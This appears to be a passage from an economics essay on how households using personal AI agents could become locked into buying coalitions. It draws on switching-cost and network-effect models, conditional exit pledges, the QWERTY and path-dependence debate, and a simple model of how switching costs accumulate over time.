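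Users disagreed more than the averages show. Sixty percent of TikTok users would rather everyone quit, but only 46% of Instagram users would. When asked directly, just 33% of TikTok users preferred a world without it, perhaps because that is a much bigger change than a four-week break on one campus. Participants also couldn't be sure the joint break would happen. An earlier account, *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2023), reports that it would go ahead only if two-thirds of the students at a university signed up, and that participants put the chance of this for Instagram at about 45%. Students are also not typical of all users, and they had no better platform to move to.

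Members in the 100-member example stay because the coalition benefits them, whereas many students in the experiment stay because a popular platform makes life worse for those who are not on it. A buying group could have this effect if insurers recovered its discount by charging more to people who buy alone. Households might then join a coalition that most of them wished did not exist. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can increase demand by making life worse for people who don't use its product. A coalition could do the same by forbidding its repair firms to serve outsiders.

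### When switching costs and network effects combine

In the 100-member example, individual switching costs only made it harder to leave. Their effect on a whole market is less predictable because they also change how rival groups compete. Jiawei Chen's *Switching Costs in Network Industries* (2009) models two forward-looking firms that set prices for 20 customers. One customer at a time enters the market and chooses between the products based on their prices, how many people already use them and the cost of switching.

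Switching costs have two opposing effects in this model. The firm with more locked-in customers charges them high prices and so loses some of them to its smaller rival. This "fat-cat effect" keeps the firms similar in size. But switching costs also make a lead last longer, so the firms compete harder for customers while they are level, and the smaller one gives up once it has fallen behind. Chen calls this the "network-solidifying effect", and it favours domination by one firm.

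The table shows which effect prevailed when customers had no alternative to the two products. Both scales are in the model's own units.

| Strength of network effect | Switching cost 0 | Switching cost 1 | Switching cost 2 | Switching cost 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| 2 | Shared | One firm dominates | Shared | Shared |
| 3 | One firm dominates | One firm dominates | One firm dominates | Shared |
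| 4 | One firm dominates | One firm dominates | One firm dominates | One firm dominates |

With a network effect of 2, firms share the market when the switching cost is 2 or 0, but a single firm dominates when it is 1. This pattern can't be predicted from the switching cost or the network effect alone. With a network effect of 3 and a switching cost of 3, the market stays shared only if the firms start out roughly equal. A firm that is already far ahead, for whatever reason, can stay ahead.

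The result changes if customers can reasonably choose neither product. Chen (2014), in *How do Switching Costs Affect Market Concentration and Prices in Network Industries?*, found that switching costs then make the market more concentrated, and also lower prices if the network effect is modest. If customers need one of the two products, switching costs generally raise prices. Kulveit expects personal agents acting alone to get poor terms from corporations, so households may be closer to this second case.

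Unlike Chen's firms, coalitions may belong to their members. The fat-cat effect depends on an owner who profits from overcharging locked-in customers. A large coalition owned by its members would have little reason to overcharge them, so smaller rivals could lose one of their main ways of winning members. Customers in Chen's model choose whatever is best at the moment, without looking ahead or acting together, so the model cannot show what agents could achieve by coordinating.

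Lower switching costs may even lead rivals to cut the links between their networks. *Switching costs and network compatibility* (Chen, 2018) found that firms with many locked-in customers are more willing to make their networks compatible, because they prefer profiting from those customers to fighting for dominance. A policy that reduces switching costs therefore tends to make networks incompatible. In the household's case, two groups that let their members trade with each other might stop allowing it once members could leave easily. Each household would then have a lower *S* but would depend more on others moving with it.

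### Conditional pledges

An obvious way out of collective lock-in is a promise to leave that takes effect only if enough others make it. Farrell and Klemperer describe such contingent contracts as promising in theory but little used. People find it tedious to locate the other members, explain the plan and track who has agreed. Agents could do all of this in minutes, each sending a message such as "I leave if 40 others do". If all 100 agents sent it, they could move at the same moment and get 119 each, so none would have to go first and none would gain by waiting.

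These pledges would need little enforcement. An agent that expects at least 40 others to leave does best by leaving too, so it has a reason to break its pledge only if it doubts that enough others will keep theirs.

Choosing how many others a pledge should require is harder. If exactly 41 members leave and nobody follows, they get 60 each instead of 99. The rest ought to follow, because the next member would get 61 by leaving and 58 by staying, but some may be slow or bound by contracts. A pledge that requires 80 others is safe even if nobody follows, but 20 refusals are enough to block it.

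Human attempts at collective exit are still small. Some of the researchers behind the social media experiment founded a company, Nomo, that works with retailers and other firms to encourage people to spend time away from social media together. Bursztyn and colleagues say it is unclear whether many people will adopt such schemes.

A large participant could start a move without pledges. If one company ran 41 of the 100 agents and moved them all, the others would gain by following. The households would then depend on that company's judgement about when to leave, and the company might have a financial interest in one of the coalitions.

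### Would agents keep to a plan?

No experiment has yet tested whether a lasting coalition of agents can leave together. In the closest experiment, Guo and colleagues let six agents sort themselves into teams and checked only whether any agent wanted to move on its own. By that measure the 100-member coalition is perfectly stable, since nobody gains by leaving alone, even though every member is missing out on 20. The paper also defines core stability, which means that no group could leave together and make all its members better off, but the experiments did not measure it. A coalition can therefore score high on such a test and still be collectively locked in.

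The experiments give some idea of how reliable pledges might be. Guo and colleagues repeatedly asked agents to compare the same teams. The agents gave the same answer 64% of the time with ordinary prompting and 86% with step-by-step guidance. In one episode, an agent kept joining and leaving the same team.

Suppose agents kept their pledges 86% of the time. If 81 members pledged, about 70 would leave. They would get 89 each, less than at the start, but the remaining members would gain by following them. If only 41 pledged, about 35 would leave. They would get 54 each and would do better to return, so the attempt would fail. A plan for leaving therefore needs a safety margin above the tipping point. Today's agents may need a smaller margin, because Guo and colleagues used models from 2024. But Guo and colleagues also expect stability to decline in larger groups, and they suggest dividing any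 group of more than about 15 agents into smaller units.

### Control of the channel and disagreement about where to go

Agents can exchange pledges only if they can reach each other, and a coalition may run the system that carries their messages. The coalition could block pledges, or read them and raise the fees of whoever signs first. It could also pay a minority to commit to staying. If 20 members do so, the other 80 gain nothing by leaving, since each would get 79 + 20 = 99. Each of the 20 gives up a gain of 20, so the coalition could stop a move worth 2,000 to all members together by paying just over 400 in total.

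Members would be better protected if their agents could also communicate outside the coalition. A trusted go-between could collect pledges to leave and reveal them only once there were enough. If the coalition saw that 81 members were about to leave, it might match the rival's offer, and everyone would gain 20 without moving.

Even with a secure channel, members may want to go to different places. If 99 of them split equally among three rivals, each of which adds 20, each member gets only 52. Farrell and Klemperer call this splintering. They cite the fax machine, which was invented in 1843 but was little used for over a century, until the industry agreed on a common standard in the late 1970s. Agents could reduce the risk by listing every destination their principals would accept and moving to the one with the most support.

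That works if members care more about staying together than about where they go. When they disagree strongly, each side may hold out, hoping the other gives way. Farrell and Klemperer warn that the delay can use up much of the gain from coordinating. Faster communication would not necessarily shorten it, because members give in when waiting costs them too much, and the main cost is the saving they forgo each month, not the time their agents spend talking.

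Pledges can also help one part of a coalition leave at the expense of the rest. Biglaiser and colleagues study this with users who either like or dislike the new platform, and find that any inefficiency comes from users splitting up when they would be better off overall in one place. Suppose 50 of the 100 members each gain an extra 60 from being on the rival, and the other 50 each lose 55 there. If the first 50 leave, they get 109 each, 10 more than before. The others do best to stay, but they get only 49 each, 50 less than before. The combined gain falls from 9,900 to 7,900. In this case, those who want to stay could pay the others slightly more than 10 each not to leave, and everyone would be better off than after a split.

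## Path dependence and the dispute over QWERTY

The household joined its group because a neighbour happened to mention it. If another neighbour had spoken first, the household might now be just as attached to the second group. Economists have argued for decades about how often such accidents leave people stuck with something inferior, and when it makes sense to call the result a mistake. Much of the argument concerns the QWERTY typewriter keyboard.

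### Why typists learned QWERTY

QWERTY, the standard English keyboard layout, is named after the first six letters of its top row. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces it to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a patent on a writing machine in 1867. The machine's typebars, the metal arms that strike the paper, tended to jam when a typist used them in quick succession, and Sholes spent years rearranging the keys to prevent this. The arms maker Remington began producing the machine in 1873, but it sold slowly, and the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s.

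Rival machines soon appeared that had no typebars to jam. Some used the "Ideal" keyboard, which put ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words in the home row. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began offering QWERTY as well. David's explanation is touch typing, which arrived in the late 1880s and used Remington's layout from the start. Three conditions then made QWERTY hard to dislodge:

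- Technical interrelatedness: a typewriter was worth more to an office that could hire people who knew its layout, and a typist's training was worth more if many offices had matching machines.
- Economies of scale: every QWERTY machine sold made QWERTY training more attractive, and every trained typist made the machines more attractive, so the system became cheaper to use as it spread.
- Quasi-irreversible investment: typists could not recover the effort of learning one layout, and had to start again to learn another.

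David compares the process to drawing balls from an urn and returning each one with another of the same colour. If the urn starts with one red ball and one white, drawing red first raises the chance of red on the next draw from 1/2 to 2/3. In a more general version, where the advantage of being ahead keeps growing, one colour eventually fills almost the whole urn, but nobody can know in advance which one.

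Typewriter makers adapted their machines to typists' existing skills, because retraining typists had become expensive just as changing a machine's layout became cheap. Makers could use any layout once typewriters no longer needed typebars. Employers had little reason to pay for retraining, because typists could take the new skill to another office.

### Which side of a coalition would adapt

In a coalition, the household's agent is the counterpart of the QWERTY typist, but it is usually much cheaper to retrain unless it was trained jointly with its partners. The household's habits, records and obligations are harder to convert. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) uses a formal model to argue that people who sensibly delegate to AI can collectively become locked into a situation where too few of them check its work. A household that has lost the habit of checking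 would struggle to tell whether a new agent was serving it well. The household also depends on its original coalition for some of its records, and on other members to release it from its promises.

If the side that is easier to convert adapts, a second group that wants experienced members will accept the first group's record format and copy its claims procedure, as typewriter makers copied QWERTY. This would reduce the household's switching cost, *S*, but it could also spread a clumsy procedure to groups that might have designed a better one.

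QWERTY tied typists to a layout but not to an employer, because they could work in any office that used it. Similarly, a household that depends on a widely used record format can still leave its group, so that dependence is probably worth accepting. The household would be in a much weaker position if only one group could read its records.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist W. Brian Arthur used a model to show how a few chance events can decide which of two technologies wins. The model first appeared in Arthur (1983), *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and became well known through Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*. It is easy to apply to coalitions.

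Suppose group A is better at repairs and group B at insurance. Households arrive one at a time, in random order, and each has its agent choose a group for good. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B, and all of them benefit from the members who joined before them. If each earlier member is worth *v* and a household's preference for its favourite is worth 10*v*, a household that prefers A compares

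10*v* + *v* · *n*(A) with *v* · *n*(B),

where *n* is the number of members each group already has. It joins B only if B is more than 10 members ahead. A household that prefers B likewise joins A only if A is more than 10 ahead.

While the groups are close in size, households follow their own preferences, so each new household is equally likely to raise or lower A's lead by one. Once either group is 11 ahead, every newcomer joins it, whatever they prefer, so its lead can only grow. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* describes this as a random walk with absorbing barriers, which are points from which the walk never returns.

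The average time to reach a barrier follows from one equation. Let *T*(*x*) be the expected number of further choices when the lead is *x*. After one more choice, the lead is equally likely to be *x* + 1 or *x* − 1, so

*T*(*x*) = 1 + ½*T*(*x* + 1) + ½*T*(*x* − 1).

*T* is 0 at +11 and −11, which gives *T*(*x*) = 121 − *x*². The chance that the leading group wins is (*x* + 11)/22.

| Current lead | Chance that the leader wins | Further choices until lock-in, on average |
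|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 121 |
| 3 | 64% | 112 |
| 5 | 73% | 96 |
| 8 | 86% | 57 |
| 10 | 95% | 21 |

If A and B start level, lock-in takes 121 choices on average, so in a town of 3,000 households, about the first 4% to choose would decide for everyone else. About half of such towns would lock in within some 90 choices, but one in ten would still be undecided after 250. If the first household joins A rather than B, A's chance of winning is 55% instead of 45%, so a neighbour's remark to that household can matter a good deal. Stronger preferences delay lock-in more than proportionally. If a household's preference is worth 20 earlier members, the barriers are at 21 and lock-in takes 441 choices on average.

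A rival also needs to act early. When A is 11 members ahead, B can still win over a household that prefers B with a discount worth slightly more than one member, but the discount must be worth more than 490 members once A is 500 ahead. Arthur concludes that small subsidies cannot reverse such a lock-in, while large ones may drive out the other option.

None of this happens if members mainly get in each other's way, for instance by competing for the same plumbers. Newcomers then avoid the larger group whenever it gets too far ahead, so both groups survive and early accidents average out. Both can also survive if the benefits of size level off. Suppose members beyond the first 50 add no benefit. A group that reaches 40 members before falling 11 behind is then safe for good, because its rival's size advantage can never be worth more than 10 members. In this example, the two groups have a slightly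 better than even chance of ending up sharing the town.

The model leaves out much of how coalitions work. Its adopters can't wait or change their minds, they gain nothing from people who join later, and nobody owns the technologies or sets prices for them. Households in coalitions renew their contracts every year, benefit from later members and receive offers from groups that want to recruit them. Arthur expects looking ahead to often make lock-in worse, since people may join whichever group they expect to win, but his critics conclude the opposite.

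### The evidence for a better keyboard

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked the keyboard story first. Their 1990 paper *The Fable of the Keys* found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to the layout that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. David had said that competition drove the industry to "the wrong system", since Dvorak's layout, which he considered better, later became available. He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s as showing that its greater efficiency repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

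The economic historian Douglas Puffert was David's research assistant on the 1985 article and later surveyed the dispute. He agrees that the dramatic claims for Dvorak rested on dubious experiments. Liebowitz and Margolis point to experiments they consider better, which suggest that retraining a QWERTY typist is never worthwhile. They also cite ergonomic studies that put Dvorak's advantage at 2% to 6% at most. Puffert relies on an estimate of about 10% by Donald Norman, an authority on ergonomics.

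Simple arithmetic also makes the Navy claim look optimistic. David quotes Apple's advertised speed gain of 20% to 40%. Even at 40%, a typist gains only four days' output in ten days of work, so the output lost to retraining would have to be less than that. If retraining took 20 days' output, an illustrative figure, the typist would need 50 days to make up the loss at a 40% gain and 500 days at 4%. At 4%, an employer who expected the typist to leave within a year would not pay for the retraining.

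### Foresight and owners

Arthur also considered a case in which everyone has the same preferences and the market still ends up with a worse option. The table gives the payoff to the next adopter.

| Previous adopters | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 16 | 19 |
| Technology B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 22 | 31 |

The first adopter chooses A because its payoff is 10, compared with 4 for B, and each later adopter has even more reason to choose A. But if a hundred people adopt, nearly all of the later ones would have been better off had everyone chosen B.

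Liebowitz and Margolis reply in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that this outcome requires an odd combination of knowledge and ignorance. If nobody knows that B will improve, nobody has overlooked anything. If everyone knows, and each payoff depends on how many people eventually adopt, they can all choose B from the start. If only a few people know, they can profit by buying the rights to B and persuading others to adopt it.

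Foresight alone does not solve the problem, however. If everybody knows the table but expects everybody else to choose A, choosing A is still sensible, because an adopter who chooses B alone gets 4 instead of 19. The argument about owners is more convincing. If the payoffs rise in steps of ten adopters, B's owner could attract the first ten by paying them just over 6 each and the next ten by paying them just over 3 each, a total of little more than 90. Once 90 people have joined, B is worth 21 more to the next adopter than A offers its first, so the owner could recover the subsidy twice over from the next ten adopters alone.

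A coalition owned by its members has no company to fund early discounts. Its founders would have to pay for them, while most of the benefit would go to members who joined later. Coalitions run by companies are therefore more likely to overcome a rival's early lead, though a company will also want to recover its money once members find it hard to leave.

Liebowitz and Margolis support their argument with the history of video recorders. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years before the rival VHS format arrived in 1977. VHS offered up to four hours of recording, against two for Betamax, and was outselling it within months. Betamax's head start didn't protect it from a format that suited buyers better. But early leads did matter later in the contest, according to research that Puffert cites. Suppliers came to support VHS because they saw others doing so,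 and rental shops stocked more films for the more common format until Sony withdrew Betamax.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis's most useful contribution is a distinction between three claims that people often confuse.

First-degree path dependence means that an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. If VHS and Betamax were equally good and VHS won by luck, nobody lost anything.

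In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. The video market would be an example if Betamax had proved better only after VHS had won, in ways nobody could have foreseen.

Third-degree path dependence is an avoidable error, which Liebowitz and Margolis call "remediable". A better outcome is or was feasible, and somebody knew how to reach it, but people still failed to do so. For example, most buyers might have preferred Betamax but chosen VHS because they didn't know that others preferred Betamax too.

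This test includes the cost of the remedy. If switching every typist and office to another keyboard would cost more than it gained, keeping QWERTY is not an error, even if another layout is faster. Only third-degree path dependence would be a market failure, and Liebowitz and Margolis doubt that it is common. Langlois (2009), in *QWERTY in the Long Run*, also sees this as the real issue in the dispute and thinks a recent attempt to defend David missed it.

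### David's reply

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, accuses the critics of circular reasoning. They infer that an outcome isn't worth correcting because nobody has corrected it, which assumes that markets correct whatever is worth correcting. When users benefit from each other's choices, economic theory gives no reason to expect the best option to win. David therefore thinks anyone who believes the best option did win should have to prove it.

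He also argues that path dependence can matter even without inefficiency, since it can determine which of several equally efficient outcomes a society gets. Puffert adds that it can decide who profits. Even when two standards would serve a market equally well, the companies behind them gain or lose depending on which one is adopted.

David's best argument is about how to count the cost of an early choice. People often patch a flawed system because each patch costs less than starting again. An economist who compares only today's options will find every patch sensible and leave out the money already spent on earlier ones. Suppose a household pays $15 a month for software that translates its group's odd record format for its bank. It would never make sense to spend $12,000 on leaving the group just to avoid that month's fee, but after five years the household would have paid $900 for a problem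 that another group would not have caused.

Britain's coal wagons may be a better example of avoidable error than QWERTY. For decades, British railways hauled coal in small, antiquated wagons, many of them owned by the collieries. According to Puffert's summary, Scott found that larger, railway-owned wagons would have cut the railways' operating costs by about 56%. But the rules obliged the railways to carry the old wagons at set rates or compensate their owners, and replacing wagons saved little until most of the old ones were gone. A remedy came only after the government had nationalised both industries. Scott did not ask whether the gains from changing the rules earlier would have exceeded the costs, so the case may not meet Liebowitz and Margolis's test.

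### A good answer to an old problem

Neil Kay, in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, questions whether QWERTY was an accident. He worked out which letters had neighbouring typebars on an 1896 Remington, because neighbouring typebars jammed most easily. He then counted how often these letters occur next to each other in Dickens's *A Tale of Two Cities*. With QWERTY, a risky pair appears about once every 860 words. On the same machine, an alphabetical keyboard would have produced one every 14 words, and Dvorak's layout one every 27. Sholes seems to have given neighbouring typebars to letters that rarely appear next to each other in English. The French, German and Italian versions follow the same principle for their own languages.

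Kay concludes that QWERTY succeeded on technical merit. This is convincing for the early machines, but it is a weaker explanation of why the layout survived, since David's point was that QWERTY kept spreading after better designs had removed the problem it solved. Kay and David can both be right, just as the household's group might have designed an excellent claims procedure for insurers with human clerks and might still follow it years after those insurers replaced the clerks with agents.

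Puffert thinks that, for historical reasons, the world has a somewhat less efficient keyboard than it could have had, but that switching would cost more than it gained. By the standard of the three degrees of path dependence, QWERTY is therefore a regrettable outcome but no longer a convincing example of a market error.

### Inferior platforms in the laboratory

Historical cases are hard to settle because nobody can rerun them with a different start, but in an experiment researchers can decide which option is better and which gets a head start. In *The Quest for QWERTY* (Hossain and Morgan, 2009), people chose between competing platforms in 60 repeated markets. Standard theory allows a market to settle on an inferior platform, but none of the 60 got stuck on one, even when it started with a substantial lead. *Competing Matchmakers* (Hossain, Minor and Morgan, 2011) found that when platforms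 differed mainly in quality, participants gathered on the more efficient one, even where both could in theory have survived.

The result was fragile. In *Platform selection in the lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) replicated it, then raised players' payoffs for some combinations of choices that were not equilibria. Players failed to coordinate after this change, even though it affected neither their best responses nor the lowest payoff they could guarantee themselves. Unlike earlier researchers, Heggedal and Helland also found that groups did worse when the inferior platform was initially the only one available.

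Early users of personal agents could be in that position if a single coalition serves their town before any rival exists. They would also have years of records and promises at stake, which participants in a short experiment can't accumulate. Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009) concluded that Hossain and Morgan's results were probably reason enough to drop the theory, but made an exception for languages, where switching is truly difficult. A household with a high *S* is more like someone who would have to learn a new language than a student who can choose again in the next round.

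### Is the household's position an error?

If the two groups are equally good, the neighbour's remark decided which one the household joined but didn't harm the household. In the earlier illustration, the second group is better because it improved its offer to $100 a month after the household had joined the first. Leaving would cost $12,000 for a gain worth $10,000. If nobody could have foreseen the better offer, the household may regret its choice, but neither joining the first group nor staying in it is an error.

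Calling the original choice an error requires showing that a better group was available two years ago and that the household's agent could have found it with reasonable effort. For example, a public comparison might have listed another group that offered the same services and let members take their records with them. The agent would also have needed some reason to think that portable records would matter later.

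The present position is an error only if some feasible change would gain more than it costs. Part of the household's switching cost may exist only because of the group's rules. Suppose the group could export the household's records for almost nothing but refuses. With the records, leaving would cost $7,000, and the household would come out $3,000 ahead, or $30 a month. If the group earns less than that from the household's membership, the household could buy the records at a price that left both better off.

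Liebowitz and Margolis would ask why the two haven't made this deal. Negotiating it might cost too much, in which case there is no avoidable error. Or the group might refuse because the other 2,999 households would then want their records too. A change in the rules could still be worthwhile, as it may have been for the coal wagons. Judging that would require counting every member's gains and losses, including the effect on insurance premiums if the households cheapest to insure left first.

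Agents may also make it an avoidable error to stay locked in where people previously had no better option. In the earlier example of a collective switching cost, 100 members could each gain 20 by moving together. If people had to organise the move themselves, and the effort outweighed their total gain of 2,000, staying would be reasonable. If their agents can organise it with almost no effort, staying is an error, because the members give up a gain they could easily have.

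Showing that the second group is better would also be harder. The newcomer test works for a household held back only by its own past. But in Arthur's model, once a group has a large enough lead, every newcomer joins it, including those who would prefer the other group if both were the same size. A fair comparison would require asking newcomers which group they would join if each already had 3,000 members.

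## How fast leaving becomes too costly

After two years, the household would have to spend $12,000 to leave its group, which is more than the second group's better offer is worth. In its first week it could have left for almost nothing, because its agent had not yet adapted to anything. So whether leaving is worthwhile depends partly on when a better offer arrives. A small model can show roughly when leaving stops being worthwhile and what changes that date. All its figures are invented, so the dates are only illustrative.

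### When the cost overtakes the gain

Let *S* again be the whole switching cost, with memory, relearning and commitments taken together. Suppose that ordinary use of the group adds *i* dollars to *S* each month. What the household has already built up loses a share *d* of its value each month, because procedures change, partners leave and old records stop mattering. *S* then grows by *i* − *dS* a month. If it starts at zero, after *t* months it is

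*S*(*t*) = (*i*/*d*)(1 − *e*⁻ᵈᵗ).

*S* rises quickly at first and levels off at *i*/*d*, where each month's additions only make up for that month's losses. Lock-in comes when *S* reaches *G*, the value today of everything the household would gain by leaving. Setting the two equal gives the date:

*T* = −(1/*d*) ln(1 − *dG*/*i*).

The formula has an answer only if *i*/*d* is greater than *G*. Otherwise *S* never reaches *G*, and leaving for the better offer is always profitable. The table shows three cases in which *G* is $10,000.

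| Added each month, *i* | Monthly rate of loss, *d* | Level at which *S* settles | Months until lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.05 | $20,000 | 14 |
| $10,000 | 0.05 | $200,000 | 1 |
| $1,000 | 0.125 | $8,000 | Never |

If nothing went out of date, lock-in would take 10 months when the household adds $1,000 a month, and one month when it adds $10,000 a month. Obsolescence at a rate of 0.05 delays the slower case by about four months. It makes almost no difference to the faster case, because very little goes out of date in a month.

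Faster obsolescence delays lock-in only modestly until the rate, *d*, gets close to a threshold. With $1,000 added each month, lock-in takes 18 months if *d* is 0.075, 26 months if it is 0.09 and 47 months if it is 0.099. Lock-in never happens if *d* is 0.1 or higher.

If adaptation and obsolescence speed up by the same factor, lock-in comes sooner. With *i* at $10,000 and *d* at 0.5, *S* still settles at $20,000, but lock-in takes six weeks instead of 14 months.

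The household's $12,000 after two years would fit a *d* of 0.05 and an *i* of about $860. With those values, *S* would have passed $10,000 after about 17.5 months. If the second group had improved its offer seven months earlier, the household would have gained by leaving.

*T* is therefore a deadline for better offers. In the 14-month case, if such offers arrive at random once every 20 months on average, there is an even chance that none arrives in time. The gain from leaving also shrinks before the deadline. *S* passes $5,000 in the sixth month, so by then the household has lost half of what it could have gained by leaving.

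A household's ordinary use of its group of agents is enough to lock the household in, without anyone else having to act. Arthur's market, by contrast, took 121 choices on average to lock in.

### Fast learners can also relearn fast

An agent that learns quickly won't necessarily lock its principal in quickly, because *i* measures how fast the replacement cost grows, and a quick learner can also replace its skills quickly.

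Suppose that full familiarity with a group's ways is worth *v* dollars a month, and that an agent closes a share *k* of the remaining gap each month. An agent that moves after *t* months has to start again. Once it has spent *s* months in the new group, it is behind where it would have been by *v*(1 − *e*⁻ᵏᵗ)*e*⁻ᵏˢ. Added up over all later months, the loss is

(*v*/*k*)(1 − *e*⁻ᵏᵗ).

This is the same curve as before, with *v* in place of *i* and the speed of learning, *k*, in place of *d*. Faster learning therefore limits the switching cost in the same way as faster obsolescence does. If *v* is $750 and *k* is 0.25, the loss levels off at $3,000, the cost of relearning in the earlier illustration. For an agent that learns twice as fast, the loss levels off at $1,500.

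Anything that takes calendar time or other people's consent to replace can make *i* large. No agent, however capable, can collect two years of electricity data in less than two years. A reputation for paying on time builds up over months, and a guarantee ends only when the other party agrees or the term runs out. But an agent could make many more promises in a month than a person would have patience for, and these promises, more than quick learning, could bring about the one-month case.

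### Waiting for better information

So far the household has known exactly what it would gain. In practice it may not know whether the second group's discount will last, so it may prefer to wait and see.

Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) analyses this problem for a firm whose selling price moves unpredictably. The firm enters a market only when the price is above its running costs plus interest on the cost of entry. Once in, it leaves only when the price is below its running costs minus interest on the cost of exit. Between these two trigger prices, the firm stays where it is, whether in the market or out of it. Economists call this hysteresis, an effect that remains after its cause has gone. Dixit found it significant even when entry and exit costs were small.

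A smaller invented example shows why waiting can pay. Leaving costs a household $1,000. It would gain $120 this year, and from next year either $180 or $60 a year for ever, with equal chance. The household will find out which in a year's time, and its discount rate is 10% a year. On average it gains $120 in every year, so leaving now is worth

120 + 120/0.1 − 1,000 = $320.

If the household waits and the news is good, leaving next year is worth 180 + 180/0.1 − 1,000 = $980. If the news is bad, the gains are worth only $660, so it stays where it is and loses nothing. Today, waiting is therefore worth

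½ × 980/1.1 ≈ $445.

Waiting costs the household this year's $120. But the household saves about $91 by paying the $1,000 a year later, and avoiding a 50% chance of losing $340 is worth about $155 today. Overall, waiting leaves it about $125 better off.

The household should still leave at once if the gain is large enough. Suppose the annual gain rises or falls by 50% each year. The household should then leave immediately only if this year's gain is at least about $156, compared with about $91 if there were no uncertainty. Between those amounts, staying for now is reasonable and not yet a sign of lock-in.

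### When waiting has a price

According to *Investment hysteresis under stochastic interest rates*, waiting has value when an investment is partly irrecoverable, its rewards are uncertain, and the investor has some freedom over timing. The paper also notes that an opportunity usually remains available if nobody takes it immediately. The household's opportunity remains available too, but it becomes more expensive as the agent keeps adapting.

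If leaving will cost *C* next year, waiting is worth ½ × (1,980 − *C*)/1.1. This exceeds the $320 from leaving now only if *C* is below $1,276. If the cost rises by about 28% over the year, or roughly 2% a month, leaving now becomes the better choice. If the cost will exceed $1,980, the household would stay even after good news, so waiting is worth nothing.

A household that ignores the rising cost of leaving will wait too long, and it could justify each delay by expecting more information. Suppose the cost rises by $300 a year. The household thinks waiting is worth $445, but it is worth $309, slightly less than leaving now. If the information is a year late, leaving without it is then worth only $20. After another year's delay, the household would lose $280 on average by leaving.

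The same mistake is more serious in the growth model. In the $156 example, the gain had to be about 71% above the level at which leaving would otherwise break even. A household that applied this margin to its $10,000 would leave at once only while *S* was below about $5,800. In the 14-month case, that covers the first seven months. The household would spend the next seven waiting for news while leaving became too costly. If it waited a year from month seven, its switching cost would more than double.

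*Sunk-Cost Hysteresis* shows that as a firm's irrecoverable costs grow, doing nothing tends to be its best choice in a wider range of conditions. If that carries over to the household, adaptation both raises its cost of leaving and puts more offers in the range where waiting seems wise. The paper also finds that well-entrenched firms become more likely to exit when changes in their circumstances are more persistent. A long-standing member would likewise have more reason to act on a lasting change in its group's rules than on one bad season of claims.

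### Small steps that add up

If the household's dependence grows by $1,000 a month, it grows by about $230 a week. In a given week, its agent might file invoices in the group's own format, accept a standing appointment with one of the group's repair firms, or guarantee part of a neighbour's bill. Each step amounts to little more than 2% of the $10,000 gain, so if the agent asks only whether the household could still leave afterwards, the answer will almost always be yes.

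A better test would estimate how much each step could cost the household. If a step adds $230 to the cost of switching, the group can charge about $2.30 a month more without losing the household, at a discount rate of 1% a month. If the step saves the household $50 once, the higher charge could cancel that saving in 22 months. An agent that counts only the $50 will accept too many such steps, but one that refuses them all would be too cautious, because a step costs the household nothing if the group never raises its charges and no better offer comes.

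Nothing marks the moment of lock-in, either. In the 14-month case, *S* grows by almost $1,000 in the first month but by only about $500 in the fourteenth, when it passes *G*. An agent that compared the two groups every month would report that leaving was worth $976 after 12 months, $441 after 13 and −$68 after 14. The household might reasonably decide that $976 was too little to bother with, and two months later it would lose money by leaving.

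People are worse at noticing gradual changes than sudden ones, such as the premium increases that made Medicare members pay attention to their plans. The household gets no bill when its switching cost rises, so it will learn of the increase only if its agent calculates and reports it. An estimate of when *S* will exceed *G* is more useful than a report of this month's *S*.

### How quickly AI systems gain from experience

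To replace the invented *i* with a measured one, researchers would first measure how much an agent improves as it gains experience. Results from recent tests vary widely, largely because the tests use different kinds of task.

In *EvoLink-Bench*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave agents streams of office, research and programming tasks in which later tasks could depend on earlier ones. They wiped the agent's files and memory before every task in one condition and kept them in another. Knowledge tasks tested whether agents could use facts, preferences and rules, while capability tasks required working code or data analysis. The table shows average scores out of 100 for five agent frameworks (the software that manages a model's tools and files), all running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra.

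| Framework | Knowledge tasks, memory wiped | Knowledge tasks, memory kept | Capability tasks, memory wiped | Capability tasks, memory kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 45.3 | 81.7 | 57.0 | 57.1 |
| Adaptive Auto-Harness | 77.5 | 90.7 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Prime Agent | 52.4 | 63.0 | 35.6 | 37.7 |
| Codex | 81.2 | 91.0 | 56.6 | 56.2 |
| Hermes | 51.0 | 56.2 | 48.7 | 57.2 |

Keeping memory raised knowledge scores by 5 to 36 points. On capability tasks, scores hardly changed for three of the five frameworks. The knowledge streams averaged about 18 tasks, so an agent that handles several errands a day could gain this much within a week.

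These results fit the household's position fairly well, since its agent's work also depends on what happened before. But the benchmark includes tasks that are hard or impossible without the earlier material, which makes memory look more valuable than it would be in a typical week. Chen and colleagues also didn't repeat their runs, so they couldn't judge how much the scores vary by chance. Facts, preferences and rules are the kind of memory an agent can most easily write down and take elsewhere, so the part of experience that grows fastest may add the least to *S*, provided the group lets the household have a copy.

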